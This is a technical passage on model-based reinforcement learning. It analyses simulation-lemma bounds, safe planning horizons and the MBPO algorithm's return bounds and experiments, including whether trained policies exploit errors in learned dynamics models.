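The bound above is loose for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02 it allows an error of 198, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to double counting, since probability that has already gone to the wrong states can't go wrong again. After t steps, at least a fraction (1−δ)ᵗ of the probability is still where it should be. This leads to the bound

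B = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

which is about 66 in the same example. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose the agent really earns 1 point per step forever, but in the model each step carries a 2% risk of entering a dead end with no reward. The real return is 100 and the model return about 34, so the error equals the bound.

The lemma also limits how much real return the agent can lose by optimising in the model. The policy that is best in reality has a model return at most B below its real return. The policy that is best in the model has at least as high a model return, and its real return is at most B below that. The agent therefore loses at most 2B, however hard it searches. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, 2B exceeds the maximum return, so the limit is informative only for more accurate models or shorter horizons.

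### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to rule out large reversals. It calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. The errors in the two returns must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. This can't happen if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

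H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

If 1/(1−γ) is no greater than H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

For ε = 1, a tolerance equal to the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Worst-case model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Largest allowed γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.969 |
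| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

A model that is never wrong by more than one percentage point is thus safe only up to a horizon of 11 steps. The common setting γ = 0.99 requires an error of no more than about 0.0001. The square-root rule, 1/(1−γ) < √(ε/δ), is a simpler sufficient condition. It gives 10 steps instead of 11 for δ = 0.01. Under this rule, doubling the horizon requires cutting the model's error to a quarter.

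A fixed tolerance of 1 is demanding when returns can reach 100. If the designer instead accepts reversals of up to 10% of the maximum return (ε = 10 at γ = 0.99), the error can be at most about 0.0011, which is ten times the limit for a tolerance of 1 but still strict.

At the safe horizon B equals ε, so by the simulation lemma the policy that is best in the model loses at most 2ε in reality. The definition of ε-exploitability alone doesn't guarantee this, because it requires both margins to exceed ε. A model that puts a terrible policy ahead by less than ε, say 0.001, does not count as ε-exploitable, however much that policy loses in reality.

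Actual reversals can be much smaller than the bound. The paper's search of random models of the three-state environment found two exploitable ones, with worst-case errors δ of 0.81 and 0.64. Their largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the tight bound allowed 8.79 and 8.52. The model with the larger δ had the smaller reversal, so δ is a poor guide to how exploitable a particular model is. The comparison somewhat overstates how loose the bound is, because the reversals were measured only over policies that take A with the same probability in every state, while the bound covers all policies.

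### Planning with a shorter horizon than the task's

A designer whose model isn't accurate enough for γ = 0.99 could train the policy with γ = 0.909 instead, but this changes the task. At γ = 0.909, the hopper's lunge has a return of about 28, compared with 22 for the steady gait, so even with a perfect model the robot would learn to lunge and fall over.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed this trade-off by separating two discount factors. One defines the task and stays fixed, while the agent uses the other for planning in the model. If the corresponding horizons are h_task and h, and the data contain n samples of every action in every state, then with high probability the agent loses at most

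(h_task − h) + 2h² √(L / 2n)

for rewards between 0 and 1. L is a logarithm that depends on the numbers of states, actions and candidate policies and on the required confidence. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness, which shrinks as h grows. The second is the cost of errors in the model, which grows with h and shrinks with more data.

Their explanation is that a long horizon lets the agent overfit. If only the immediate reward counts, just one policy can be optimal, whatever the dynamics (barring ties). As the horizon grows, more policies are optimal under some dynamics, until nearly all are. A short horizon therefore leaves fewer candidates, and picking the highest of fewer noisy estimates produces a smaller overestimate.

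To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, all with a task discount factor of 0.99. They fitted models to between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random actions. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, far below the task's 0.99.

The bound predicts the direction of this effect much better than its size. For an environment of that size and 95% confidence, it favours a horizon of 10 only after roughly 5,000 to 11,000 samples of each action in each state, while the experiments had at most about 25. A practical alternative is cross-validation, in which the agent plans in a model fitted to part of the data and evaluates the resulting policy in a model fitted to the rest. In the experiments this came close to the best fixed discount factor for every amount of data,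 although small validation sets can bias the evaluation.

The random environments probably favoured short horizons. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so the agent was rarely far from any reward and seldom needed a long plan. The loss from planning over a short horizon depends on the structure of the rewards and dynamics. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study this dependence for accurate models in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. Short horizons suit the hopper less well, because the penalty for a bad gait arrives many steps later.

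### Finite states and worst-case errors

Both the inevitability theorem and the safe horizon assume finitely many states and actions. In a continuous state space like the hopper's, a millimetre's error can raise the total variation distance to its maximum. With δ = 1, the safe horizon is 1 + ε, which is two steps when the tolerance ε is 1. The safe horizon could therefore give no useful guarantee even for a model that predicts the hopper's motion almost perfectly.

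Even in a finite environment, δ is hard to measure. It is the largest error over all states and actions, so a single action that the agent has never tried could determine it. Estimates also improve slowly with more trials. Estimating a 50% probability to within 0.01 (one standard error) takes 2,500 trials, and estimating it to within 0.0001 takes 25 million. The agent would need that many for every action in every state, including states that no sensible policy would visit. The return bounds of Janner and colleagues avoid this requirement by averaging the model's error over the states in the data, but they must then account for how far the new policy moves away from those data.

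## The return bounds behind short rollouts

Janner and colleagues prove three lower bounds on a policy's real return. Each is a model-based estimate of the return minus a penalty for possible errors. If a new policy's bound is higher than the current policy's real return, the new policy must be better. Taken at face value, the first two bounds are reasons not to use a model at all. The third supports some use of one, but only after the paper replaces one of the worst-case assumptions with an experimental result.

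### Model error and policy change

Let π_D be the policy that collected the data and π the new policy. The penalties depend on two quantities, both measured in total variation distance:

- The model error ε_m is the average distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state and reward, over the states that π_D visits at a given time step. If the average differs between time steps, ε_m is the largest one.
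- The policy change ε_π is the largest distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of π_D and π.

Because ε_m is an average over the data, a designer can estimate it from held-out transitions, unlike the simulation lemma's worst-case error δ.

If no reward is larger than r_max in size, Theorem 4.1 states that

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − [ 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1−γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1−γ) ]

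The proof compares two processes that begin in the same states and differ by at most ε at each step. Each step adds at most ε to the difference between their state distributions, so after t steps that difference is at most tε. If the two policies also differ, the choice of action at step t adds another ε_π. Multiplying by 2r_max turns a difference in probability into a difference in expected reward, and discounting step t by γᵗ and summing gives the difference in return. The sum of tγᵗ is γ/(1−γ)², so errors that accumulate over time scale with the square of the effective horizon. The error from the choice of action is multiplied only by the sum of γᵗ, which is 1/(1−γ).

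The proof can't directly compare π in the real environment with π in the model, because ε_m measures the model's error only on the states that the old policy, π_D, visits. It therefore compares π with π_D in the real environment, and then π_D in the real environment with π in the model. The policies differ in both comparisons, so ε_π counts twice.

### Why the first bound is so loose

Janner and colleagues give no numerical example, so the worked figures from here on are illustrative calculations from the published formulas, not results from the papers. Suppose γ = 0.99, the maximum reward is 1, and ε_m = ε_π = 0.01. The comparison between the two policies in the real environment adds 200 to the penalty, and the comparison with the model adds 398, for a total of 598. The bound is vacuous because no return can exceed 100.

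These errors are not large. If a policy draws a joint's torque from a Gaussian, moving the mean by only a fortieth of a standard deviation gives a policy change of 0.01. Both errors would have to be about 0.00017 to bring the penalty down to 10 points.

Part of the excess comes from adding up the errors. In the comparison with the model, the two processes differ by 0.02 per step, so the summed difference between their states reaches the maximum possible after 50 steps and twice that maximum after 100. Lobel and Parr found the same overcounting in the simulation lemma.

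In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews of the paper, one reviewer asked how tight the bound was. The authors' published response described an environment shaped like a branching tree, where a single different action separates two trajectories permanently. If two agents differ with probability ε at each step, their distributions differ by exactly 1 − (1−ε)ᵗ after t steps, which is close to tε only when t is much smaller than 1/ε. For ε = 0.02, the two values are 0.18 and 0.20 after 10 steps, but 0.87 and 2 after 100. Unlike an agent in the tree, a hopper can recover from a different action. It can push off a little too hard and be back in its usual gait a few steps later.

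Comparing the two returns by way of the old policy loosens the bound even more. If the model is perfect, ε_m = 0 and the model return equals the real return for every policy, yet with ε_π = 0.01 the penalty is still 400.

The quadratic dependence on the horizon is harder to remove. Lobel and Parr show that the standard simulation lemma is the best possible linear approximation when errors are close to zero. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how the model is trained, because a tighter analysis of the lemma can't help much. That is reasonable for the lemma, but Theorem 4.1 also has plenty of slack that doesn't come from the lemma.

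### Branched rollouts

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the agent simulates whole episodes, which gives errors the most time to compound. Janner and colleagues instead consider branched rollouts, which start from states that an earlier policy reached in the real environment and then follow the new policy in the model for k steps. The original Dyna corresponds to k = 1.

Suppose the hopper is in mid-air at step 600 of a recorded episode. The model can start from there and predict the next five steps without predicting the 600 before them. But an older policy chose the actions in those 600 steps, and the new policy might have reached a different state. In a later blog post, *Model-based reinforcement learning*, Janner (2020) describes this as a tradeoff between off-policy error, which comes from using an old policy's data, and the model's bias.

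The bounds for this scheme use a branched return, η_branch[π]. In the proof, the state at step t comes from following the old policy π_D in the real environment until step t − k, then the new policy π in the model for the last k steps. The branched return equals the old policy's real return when k = 0 and approaches the new policy's model return as k grows.

Theorem 4.2 states that

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γᵏ+2)ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) ]

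The two terms that contain a power of γ add up to γᵏε_π/(1−γ)², so the bracket is equal to

γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + 2ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)

The first term accounts for the error from starting rollouts in the old policy's states. It shrinks as k grows, because the old policy generates less of the trajectory when the rollout is longer. The last term accounts for the model's errors and grows with every rollout step.

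Extending the rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers some terms of the penalty by a total of γᵏε_π/(1−γ), which is at most ε_π/(1−γ), but raises another by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is at least twice as much. The penalty is therefore smallest at k = 0, when the agent doesn't use the model at all. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, and ε_m and ε_π both equal to 0.01, the penalty is 204 for k = 0, 208 for k = 1 and 245 for k = 10.

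However, a small penalty doesn't make a bound useful for training. At k = 0, the bound guarantees only that a slightly changed policy can't be much worse than the old one. The branched return doesn't depend on the new policy in this case, so leaving the policy unchanged maximises the bound. Comparing penalties shows how well each branched return approximates the real return, but not which rollout length leads to the best policy.

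### How well models generalise to new policies

The 2ε_π in the penalty for each model step comes from a worst-case assumption. The designer knows the model's error only on the old policy's data, so the proof allows for the model being completely wrong wherever the new policy acts differently. The error under the new policy could then be as high as ε_m + 2ε_π.

Janner and colleagues tested how quickly the error grows in practice. They trained models on different amounts of data from one policy, continued to optimise the policy without retraining the models, and measured each model's loss on the policies that followed. The loss rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. Models trained on more data started with a lower loss, and their loss rose more slowly.

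This suggests replacing the worst case with an estimate. If ε_m′ is the model error under the new policy and c is the measured rate of increase, then for small changes

ε_m′ ≈ ε_m + cε_π

The worst-case analysis amounts to setting c = 2. If ε_m = 0.02 and ε_π = 0.1, the estimated error is 0.22 with c = 2 and 0.05 with c = 0.3.

The measurement supports the general idea better than it supports any particular value of c. The experiment compared the model's loss with the KL divergence between the policies, another measure of how much two distributions differ, whereas the theorems need total variation distance for both. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 guarantees a distance of at most 0.1. Because of the square root, the rate differs between the two measures. The measured rate also describes only policies close to the original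 one. And if the later policies learned from real experience, the test would miss the errors that a policy finds when it trains on the model.

Prediction loss can be a poor substitute for total variation distance. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a small squared error in the predicted state doesn't imply a small distance between distributions. He cites experiments in which models of raw images produced configurations that the real system could never reach. Jiang suspects that this mismatch in the one-step error, more than the accumulation of errors, gave model-based methods their reputation for compounding error.

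### What the third bound recommends

Theorem 4.3 uses the error under the new policy directly:

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1−γ) + kε_m′/(1−γ) ]

(The main text of the paper defines ε_m′ on the old policy's states, but the proof in the appendix needs it on the new policy's.) The bracket simplifies to

γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m′/(1−γ)

Each extra step now adds ε_m′/(1−γ) to the penalty and removes γᵏε_π/(1−γ) from it. The first step reduces the penalty if ε_m′ is less than ε_π, and further steps help until γᵏε_π falls below ε_m′. The best length is therefore about ln(ε_π/ε_m′)/(1−γ).

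With the estimate for ε_m′, the condition becomes ε_m + cε_π < ε_π. This requires c to be less than 1 and the policy change ε_π to be greater than ε_m/(1−c), which is about 0.029 for ε_m = 0.02 and c = 0.3. If the policy has barely changed, real data already show how it behaves and a model adds little. The paper's response to reviewers makes the related point that a model can allow larger policy changes provided it generalises well.

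For γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m′ = 0.05, the best k is 69, which gives a penalty of about 1,690, compared with 2,000 for k = 0. The bound is still vacuous because the highest possible return is 100, but it is now tighter with model rollouts of this length than with none.

The table shows how this changes with the model error when ε_π is fixed at 0.1. The last column, from a lemma in the same appendix, gives the penalty for simulating the new policy in the model from the start of the episode, without branching.

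| Model error ε_m′ | Best k in Theorem 4.3 | Penalty at that k | Penalty for full-length model rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 11 | 1,989 | 1,782 |
| 0.05 | 69 | 1,690 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 658 | 198 |
| 0.001 | 459 | 112 | 20 |

In every row, full-length rollouts have a smaller penalty than the supposedly best branched rollouts. The reason is a shortcut in the proof. After t steps, a branched rollout can contain at most t model steps, but the proof charges for all k of them even when t is smaller. If the charge is for t or k steps, whichever is smaller, the bracket becomes

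[ γε_m′ + γᵏ(ε_π − γε_m′) ] / (1−γ)²

This expression has no best intermediate rollout length. If ε_π is greater than γε_m′, it keeps falling as k grows, so the longest rollout is best. If ε_π is less than γε_m′, k = 0 is best. The shortcut produces the optimum at 69 steps, which doesn't reflect a real balance between the two kinds of error.

Theorem 4.3 therefore supports using a model when its error under the new policy is small compared with the policy change. It doesn't support the specific rollout lengths of 1 to 25 steps that MBPO uses in practice. Janner and colleagues claim only that the best k is above zero for a sufficiently accurate model, and they acknowledge that this does not immediately suggest an algorithm. Later accounts sometimes claim more. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the theorem as a justification for short rollouts,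 although the recommended length grows as the model improves. One NeurIPS reviewer found the conclusions of the analysis limited, given its large role in the MBPO paper.

The theorem favors long rollouts when the model is nearly perfect. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that errors accumulate with rollout length. The objection is weak because a nearly perfect model has little error to accumulate, and a longer rollout depends less on where the old policy went.

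Their other objection is more serious. The theorem is about random transitions, but the experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose transitions are deterministic. For a deterministic transition, even a very accurate Gaussian prediction has a total variation distance of 1 from the true transition. Then ε_m′ = 1, and ε_π can't exceed 1. Read literally, the theorem therefore implies that the model should never be used on these tasks, even though MBPO succeeded on them.

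Other derivations lead to different conclusions about rollout length. Fan and Ramadge prove bounds for both random and deterministic transitions in which the error always grows with the expected length of the branch. These bounds favour short rollouts but don't identify a particular length at which to stop. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) extends the branched bound to agents that must adapt to new tasks, and finds that the best k is 1. Frauenknecht and colleagues later proved a guarantee for rollouts that stay where the model is reliable, and whose length therefore varies with the state.

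### Limiting the policy change instead

A year before MBPO, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, took a different approach. They kept full-length model rollouts and limited how far the policy could move in each round. Their penalty D has to meet three requirements:

- The real return is at least the model return minus D, for every policy within a distance Δ of the current one.
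- D is zero if the model is perfect.
- The agent can estimate D from the current policy's real trajectories, without running each candidate policy.

In each round, the algorithm chooses a new policy and a new model together to maximise model return minus D, while keeping the policy within the limit. Luo and colleagues prove that the real return then never falls from one round to the next and converges to the return of a local optimum.

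The return never falls because the algorithm can always keep the current policy and choose the true dynamics as the model. D is zero for that choice, so its score is the current policy's real return. Whatever the algorithm chooses must score at least as high, and the new policy's real return is at least as high as that score. This proof would fail with the penalty in Theorem 4.1, which can be 400 even for a perfect model.

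The argument requires that the true dynamics be among the models the algorithm can choose, and that the algorithm find the best combination of policy and model in every round. Training neural networks by gradient descent guarantees neither condition.

Luo and colleagues propose several penalties. One assumes that the value function is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. The penalty can then depend on the distance between the predicted and actual next states, so an error of a millimetre adds little to it. Jiang thinks that smoothness may also explain why models trained on squared error often work. But Fan and Ramadge doubt that the assumption holds for robots, because when a robot is barely balanced, a small push can decide whether it falls and loses all its later rewards.

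Another penalty measures errors by their effect on the predicted return. For each state, the error is the difference between the model's value for its own predicted next state and its value for the true next state. A small mistake about the hopper's lean therefore counts for little in a stable posture and for a lot when it is about to topple. With κ = γ/(1−γ), the penalty is

D = κε_avg + κ²Δε_max

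where ε_avg is the average error on the current policy's states and ε_max is the largest error in any state. For γ = 0.99, κ is 99. An average error of 0.1 points of return then costs 9.9 points, which is tolerable. But if the largest error is 1 point, a policy limit of Δ = 0.01 adds another 98. The agent can't reliably estimate that largest error from its own trajectories either, so this penalty doesn't fully meet the third requirement.

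Luo and colleagues tested an algorithm, SLBO, that drops the explicit limit on policy change. They found the model accurate enough around the current policy to do without the limit. SLBO also drops the preference for models that predict high returns, because that preference tended to make training unstable. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover SLBO, just as Theorem 4.3 doesn't determine MBPO's rollout lengths.

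An experiment supported one practical recommendation from the theory. The smoothness-based penalty depends on the unsquared distance between the predicted and actual states, so SLBO trains its model on that distance. When Luo and colleagues switched to the more common squared distance, performance was significantly worse on four of the five simulated tasks.

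## The MBPO algorithm and its original experiments

MBPO doesn't limit how much the policy can change in each round. It uses short rollouts from recorded states to contain the model's errors. The return bounds don't determine how short the rollouts should be, so Janner and colleagues chose the lengths by experiment. The main evidence for the method is therefore its performance in simulation.

### One pass through the algorithm

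MBPO keeps real and synthetic transitions in separate datasets. A random policy supplies the first real transitions, so that the model has something to fit. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Train seven probabilistic networks on the real dataset, each on its own resampled copy, to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Take one action in the real environment with the current policy, and add the transition to the real dataset.
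3. Draw 400 states at random from the real dataset.
4. From each of these states, run the current policy in the model for k steps. At every step, pick one network at random and sample the next state and reward from its prediction. Add the resulting transitions to the synthetic dataset.
5. Update SAC's critics and actor 20 or 40 times on batches of synthetic transitions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the agent has taken 1,000 real steps (one epoch), then return to step 1.

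Suppose the hopper's foot has just landed in one of the 400 states. When the agent recorded this state, its old policy pushed off gently. The current policy pushes off harder, and the third network, say, predicts the next posture and reward. If k is 2, the policy then chooses an action in the predicted posture, and perhaps the sixth network predicts the result. This gives SAC two transitions with actions from the current policy, although the agent may never have pushed off that hard from that posture.

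Step 3 is equally likely to start a rollout from any recorded state, old or new. After 100,000 real steps, about half of the rollouts start from states that the agent visited in its first 50,000 steps, when its policy was worse. This gives the policy a lot of training in recovering from awkward postures, but fewer rollouts start from the states it now visits most.

In practice, MBPO differs from this outline in several ways. According to *COPlanner* (2023), a later method that builds on it, rollouts use only the best five of the seven networks, and SAC trains on a mixture of 95% synthetic and 5% real transitions. MBPO also refits its model more often than once per epoch. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the interval as 250 real steps on most tasks and 1,000 on Humanoid, a simulated human figure.

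According to the page that accompanies the code, *Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), anyone who applies MBPO to a new environment also has to supply a termination function, a rule that specifies which states end an episode. For the hopper, this rule defines exactly which predicted postures count as a fall. MBPO has to learn the reward but is given this rule, so a policy can't benefit from a fallen posture being misclassified as upright. It can still benefit if the model predicts an upright posture where the real hopper would have fallen.

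### Settings and the rollout schedule

Janner and colleagues used different settings for different tasks:

| Task | Real steps in training | SAC updates per real step | Rollout length k |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 400,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Walker2d | 300,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Hopper | 125,000 | 20 | from 1 to 15 over epochs 20–100 |
| Ant | 300,000 | 20 | from 1 to 25 over epochs 20–100 |
| Humanoid | 300,000 | 20 | from 1 to 25 over epochs 20–300 |

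A sixth task, Inverted Pendulum, took only 15 epochs and also used k = 1. Each network had four hidden layers of 200 units, or 400 units for Humanoid.

On three of the tasks, k grows during training, which suits a model that improves as data accumulate. For Hopper, the rollout length at epoch e is

k(e) = min( max( 1 + 14 × (e − 20)/80, 1 ), 15 )

This gives 1 until epoch 20 and 15 from epoch 100. At epoch 60, halfway between the two, it gives 1 + 14 × 40/80 = 8.

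The 400 rollouts per real step produce up to 400 synthetic transitions at first, 3,200 at epoch 60 and 6,000 after epoch 100. Rollouts in which the hopper falls end early and produce fewer. Over all of training, the model produces roughly 400 million synthetic transitions from 125,000 real ones.

With SAC's usual batch size of 256, 20 updates draw 5,120 transitions, of which about 4,900 are synthetic. On average, SAC therefore uses each synthetic transition about 12 times when k = 1 and less than once when k = 15. Raising k thus both takes the rollouts further from the real data and reduces how often SAC reuses each synthetic transition.

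The schedules are adjustable. *COPlanner*, for example, raises k only to 4 on Hopper and to 15 on Ant. Finding a good schedule for a new task takes several training runs in the real environment, and the learning curve for the best schedule doesn't include the experience used to test the others. This extra experience is easy to collect in a simulator, but on a physical robot it could cancel out much of what the model saves.

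### Training for a long task with short rollouts

If every rollout starts where an episode starts, it has to be as long as the episode for the policy to practise the later part. Janner and colleagues point out that this had led earlier researchers, including Kurutach and colleagues, to test their methods on shortened tasks. Branched rollouts can be much shorter because they start from states in the real dataset. Those states come from the tenth step of an episode as well as the nine-hundredth, so even one-step rollouts cover the whole episode.

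A one-step rollout includes only the immediate reward, and SAC's critic estimates the rewards that come later. The critic learns the value of the predicted next state from other transitions that start in similar states, and those estimates depend in turn on the values of states further ahead. Over many updates, a fall or a reward affects the estimated values of states hundreds of steps earlier, even though each rollout is only one step long.

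Shortening rollouts therefore differs from lowering the discount factor, which made the hopper prefer to lunge and fall. With γ = 0.99 and k = 1, the hopper still prefers the steady gait because the critic's low value estimate for a toppling posture reflects the rewards lost after a fall.

The critic can also spread the model's errors. Short rollouts limit how far predicted states can drift from reality, but if the model makes an action look too good, the critic passes the inflated value back to every state that leads to it. The robot's impossible leap takes only one step, so if the model predicts that it succeeds, the error will mislead the policy even with k = 1, until data from real failures corrects the model.

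There is no reason to expect short rollouts to prevent every kind of exploitation. They should help most with exploitation that requires a long simulated trajectory, such as when the policy reaches states where the model's predictions no longer resemble the real environment.

### Results on simulated robots

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with the standard episode length of 1,000 steps. They ran each method five times per task and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the return. The comparison included five other methods:

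- SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which use no model.
- PETS, which plans with an ensemble and has no policy network.
- SLBO, the algorithm of Luo and colleagues, which trains a policy on rollouts from the starting states.
- STEVE, which uses short model rollouts to improve the critic's targets.

MBPO learned much faster than the model-free methods, about ten times faster on some tasks, and reached a similar final return. On Ant, a four-legged figure, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Ant was also difficult for PETS, perhaps because planning must search over the torques of eight joints at every step. MBPO learned Hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time (about 105,000 steps) and Walker2d, a two-legged figure, in 40 minutes (about 300,000 steps), since both simulations advance by 0.008 seconds per step.

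On Ant, MBPO used less real experience than SAC but more computation. SAC normally makes one update per real step, so 3 million steps mean 3 million updates. MBPO made 20 updates for each of its 300,000 steps, or 6 million, and also had to train seven networks and generate the rollouts. The code page suggests fitting the model less often to shorten training, but warns that this may reduce sample efficiency.

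Five runs are few for methods whose results vary from run to run, but a tenfold difference on Ant is too large to be due to the random seeds. It is harder to tell which part of MBPO is responsible, because MBPO differs from SLBO, for example, in its model, policy algorithm and number of updates, as well as in where its rollouts start. The timing of updates also differs between methods. According to a table in ICLR Blogposts' *Fair Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Comparisons with Explicit and Consistent Update Frequency*, PETS refits its model once per episode, while MBPO refits every 250 steps.

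Reviewers of the paper by Janner and colleagues raised the same concern. One thought the paper compared "mixed bags" of components that researchers could combine freely, and was still puzzled by the size of MBPO's lead. Another saw MBPO as close to ME-TRPO, the ensemble method of Kurutach and colleagues, with SAC in place of TRPO. This reviewer asked whether SAC with an ensemble but without the short rollouts would have done as well.

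### More updates without a model

The experiments that changed one component at a time all used the Hopper task. The simplest one removed the model to test whether MBPO learns quickly only because it makes many more updates per real step than SAC usually does. Janner and colleagues ran SAC with as many updates as MBPO but with real data only. It learned slightly faster than ordinary SAC but remained well behind MBPO, so the synthetic data do contribute to MBPO's speed.

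Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) later trained SAC on Hopper with 32 updates per real step, in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, and got poor results. Resetting SAC's networks every 100,000 steps improved performance significantly. This suggests that SAC did poorly because its networks had overfitted their early data and could no longer learn well from new data, rather than because it lacked good data.

MBPO did not have this problem at 32 updates, and resetting its policy and critics made it perform worse. When Qiao and colleagues varied the number of updates from 1 to 80, MBPO's performance improved up to 40 and declined at 80. They suggest that synthetic data protect SAC from overfitting because they are much more plentiful than real data and because the model's noise works like data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of examples to a training set. In his blog post, Janner similarly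 describes a model as a learned method of producing extra training data.

Extra updates helped SAC slightly in one of the two papers but harmed it in Qiao and colleagues' paper, possibly because they trained for 400,000 steps and overfitting had more time to reduce performance. Both sets of results fit the view that much of the model's value lies in making frequent updates safe. If so, MBPO doesn't need long rollouts to be useful, which would explain why one-step rollouts do so well.

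### Longer and shorter rollouts

Janner and colleagues got their best Hopper results by raising k from 1 to 15 during training. Keeping k at 1 throughout kept much of the benefit, and they call this simple version surprisingly hard to beat. It also did better than recent methods that used longer rollouts from the starting states.

They also tried much longer rollouts. At 200 steps the model was still accurate enough for the policy to learn, but less well than with shorter rollouts. At 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. These experiments kept the ensemble, SAC and the branching from real states, so they are the closest evidence in the paper on the reviewer's question. They show that an ensemble with SAC does worse when the rollouts are very long.

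The experiment doesn't show that exploitation caused the decline. A policy trained on 500-step rollouts could fail because it found a trick that works only in the model, in which case its return in the model would be high. It could also fail because most of its training data were nonsense, in which case its return might be low in both the model and the environment. Janner and colleagues blame inaccuracy and don't report these policies' returns in the model.

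They also see the result as agreeing with their theory, but the agreement is loose, because the third bound favours rollouts of hundreds of steps when the model is accurate. The strong performance of k = 1 is better evidence for short rollouts than the bound is. However, it comes from a single task, Hopper, on which the model is unusually accurate and longer rollouts still did somewhat better.

### Using the model to improve the critic's targets

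Instead of producing new training examples, a model can improve the targets for real ones. Feinberg and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as model-based value expansion (MVE). SAC's usual target for a real transition is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state (leaving aside the entropy bonus). MVE runs the model for H steps from that next state and uses the target

r + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … + γᴴr̂_H + γᴴ⁺¹Q(ŝ_H, â_H)

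Here r is the real reward, r̂₁ to r̂_H are predicted rewards, and ŝ_H and â_H are the state and action at the end of the rollout. With H = 0, this is the usual target. If every reward is 2, H is 5, and the critic's estimate for the last state and action is 150, the target is about 152.9.

A longer expansion relies more on the model and less on the critic, but with γ = 0.99 the critic's errors shrink only slightly. If the critic overestimates the last value by 20, the usual target is too high by 19.8 and the five-step target by 18.8. Speed is probably the more important benefit, because one update can carry information about rewards back over six steps instead of one.

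Buckman and colleagues introduced STEVE in the same year. It computes targets for several values of H, so there is no need to choose one, then uses ensembles to estimate the variance of each target and gives those with low variance more weight. Suppose a short expansion gives a target of 150 with a variance of 4, and a longer one gives 160 with a variance of 16. The first gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined target is 152. If the networks' predictions disagree further ahead, STEVE in effect shortens its rollouts.

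MBPO did better than both methods, but Janner and colleagues note that other differences, such as the choice of policy algorithm, make the comparison hard to interpret. For a fairer comparison, they added H-step targets to SAC. The targets helped, and a single model step was again surprisingly competitive. Adding value expansion to MBPO brought no improvement in preliminary tests, possibly because both techniques give the critic much the same information.

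### Did the policy exploit the model?

To test for exploitation, Janner and colleagues first checked how well the Hopper model predicts long sequences. They recorded 450 steps of hopping in the real environment and replayed the same actions 1,000 times in the model. Over the sequence, the average predicted motion gradually lost its regular up-and-down pattern and the predictions spread further apart.

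Janner and colleagues then compared a trained policy's cumulative returns in the model and in the real environment, and found that the two were highly correlated. They conclude that a policy trained on sufficiently short rollouts "may not exploit the model at all". They add that the models for other tasks are not necessarily as accurate, but that model returns tended to underestimate real returns on all of those tasks.

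The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a cumulative return is a running total. A hopping policy earns a positive reward at almost every step, so the predicted and real totals rise together in any model that keeps the hopper upright. If the model predicted 3 points per step and the policy really earned 1, the correlation would be perfect even though the model return was three times too high. The important measures are the size of the gap between the two returns and whether it grew during training.

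The underestimation is more informative, since a policy that relied heavily on errors in its favour would normally have a higher return in the model than in reality. But it does not rule out exploitation either. Suppose the model return starts 50 points below the real return and ends 10 points below it. The model still underestimates the policy, but the policy's return has risen 40 points more in the model than in reality. Detecting this would require measurements from before and after the policy's training, but the published comparison covers only a trained policy.

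Long model rollouts can also underestimate returns simply because small errors accumulate until the simulated hopper falls, which ends its rewards. A policy can lose reward this way over hundreds of steps and still benefit from a model error within the first few. MBPO never trains on such long rollouts (k is at most 15 on Hopper), and SAC trains the policy to increase the critic's estimate of return. A more direct test would compare this estimate with the real return from the same states, just before each refit of the model, when the policy has had the most time to adapt to the model's current errors.

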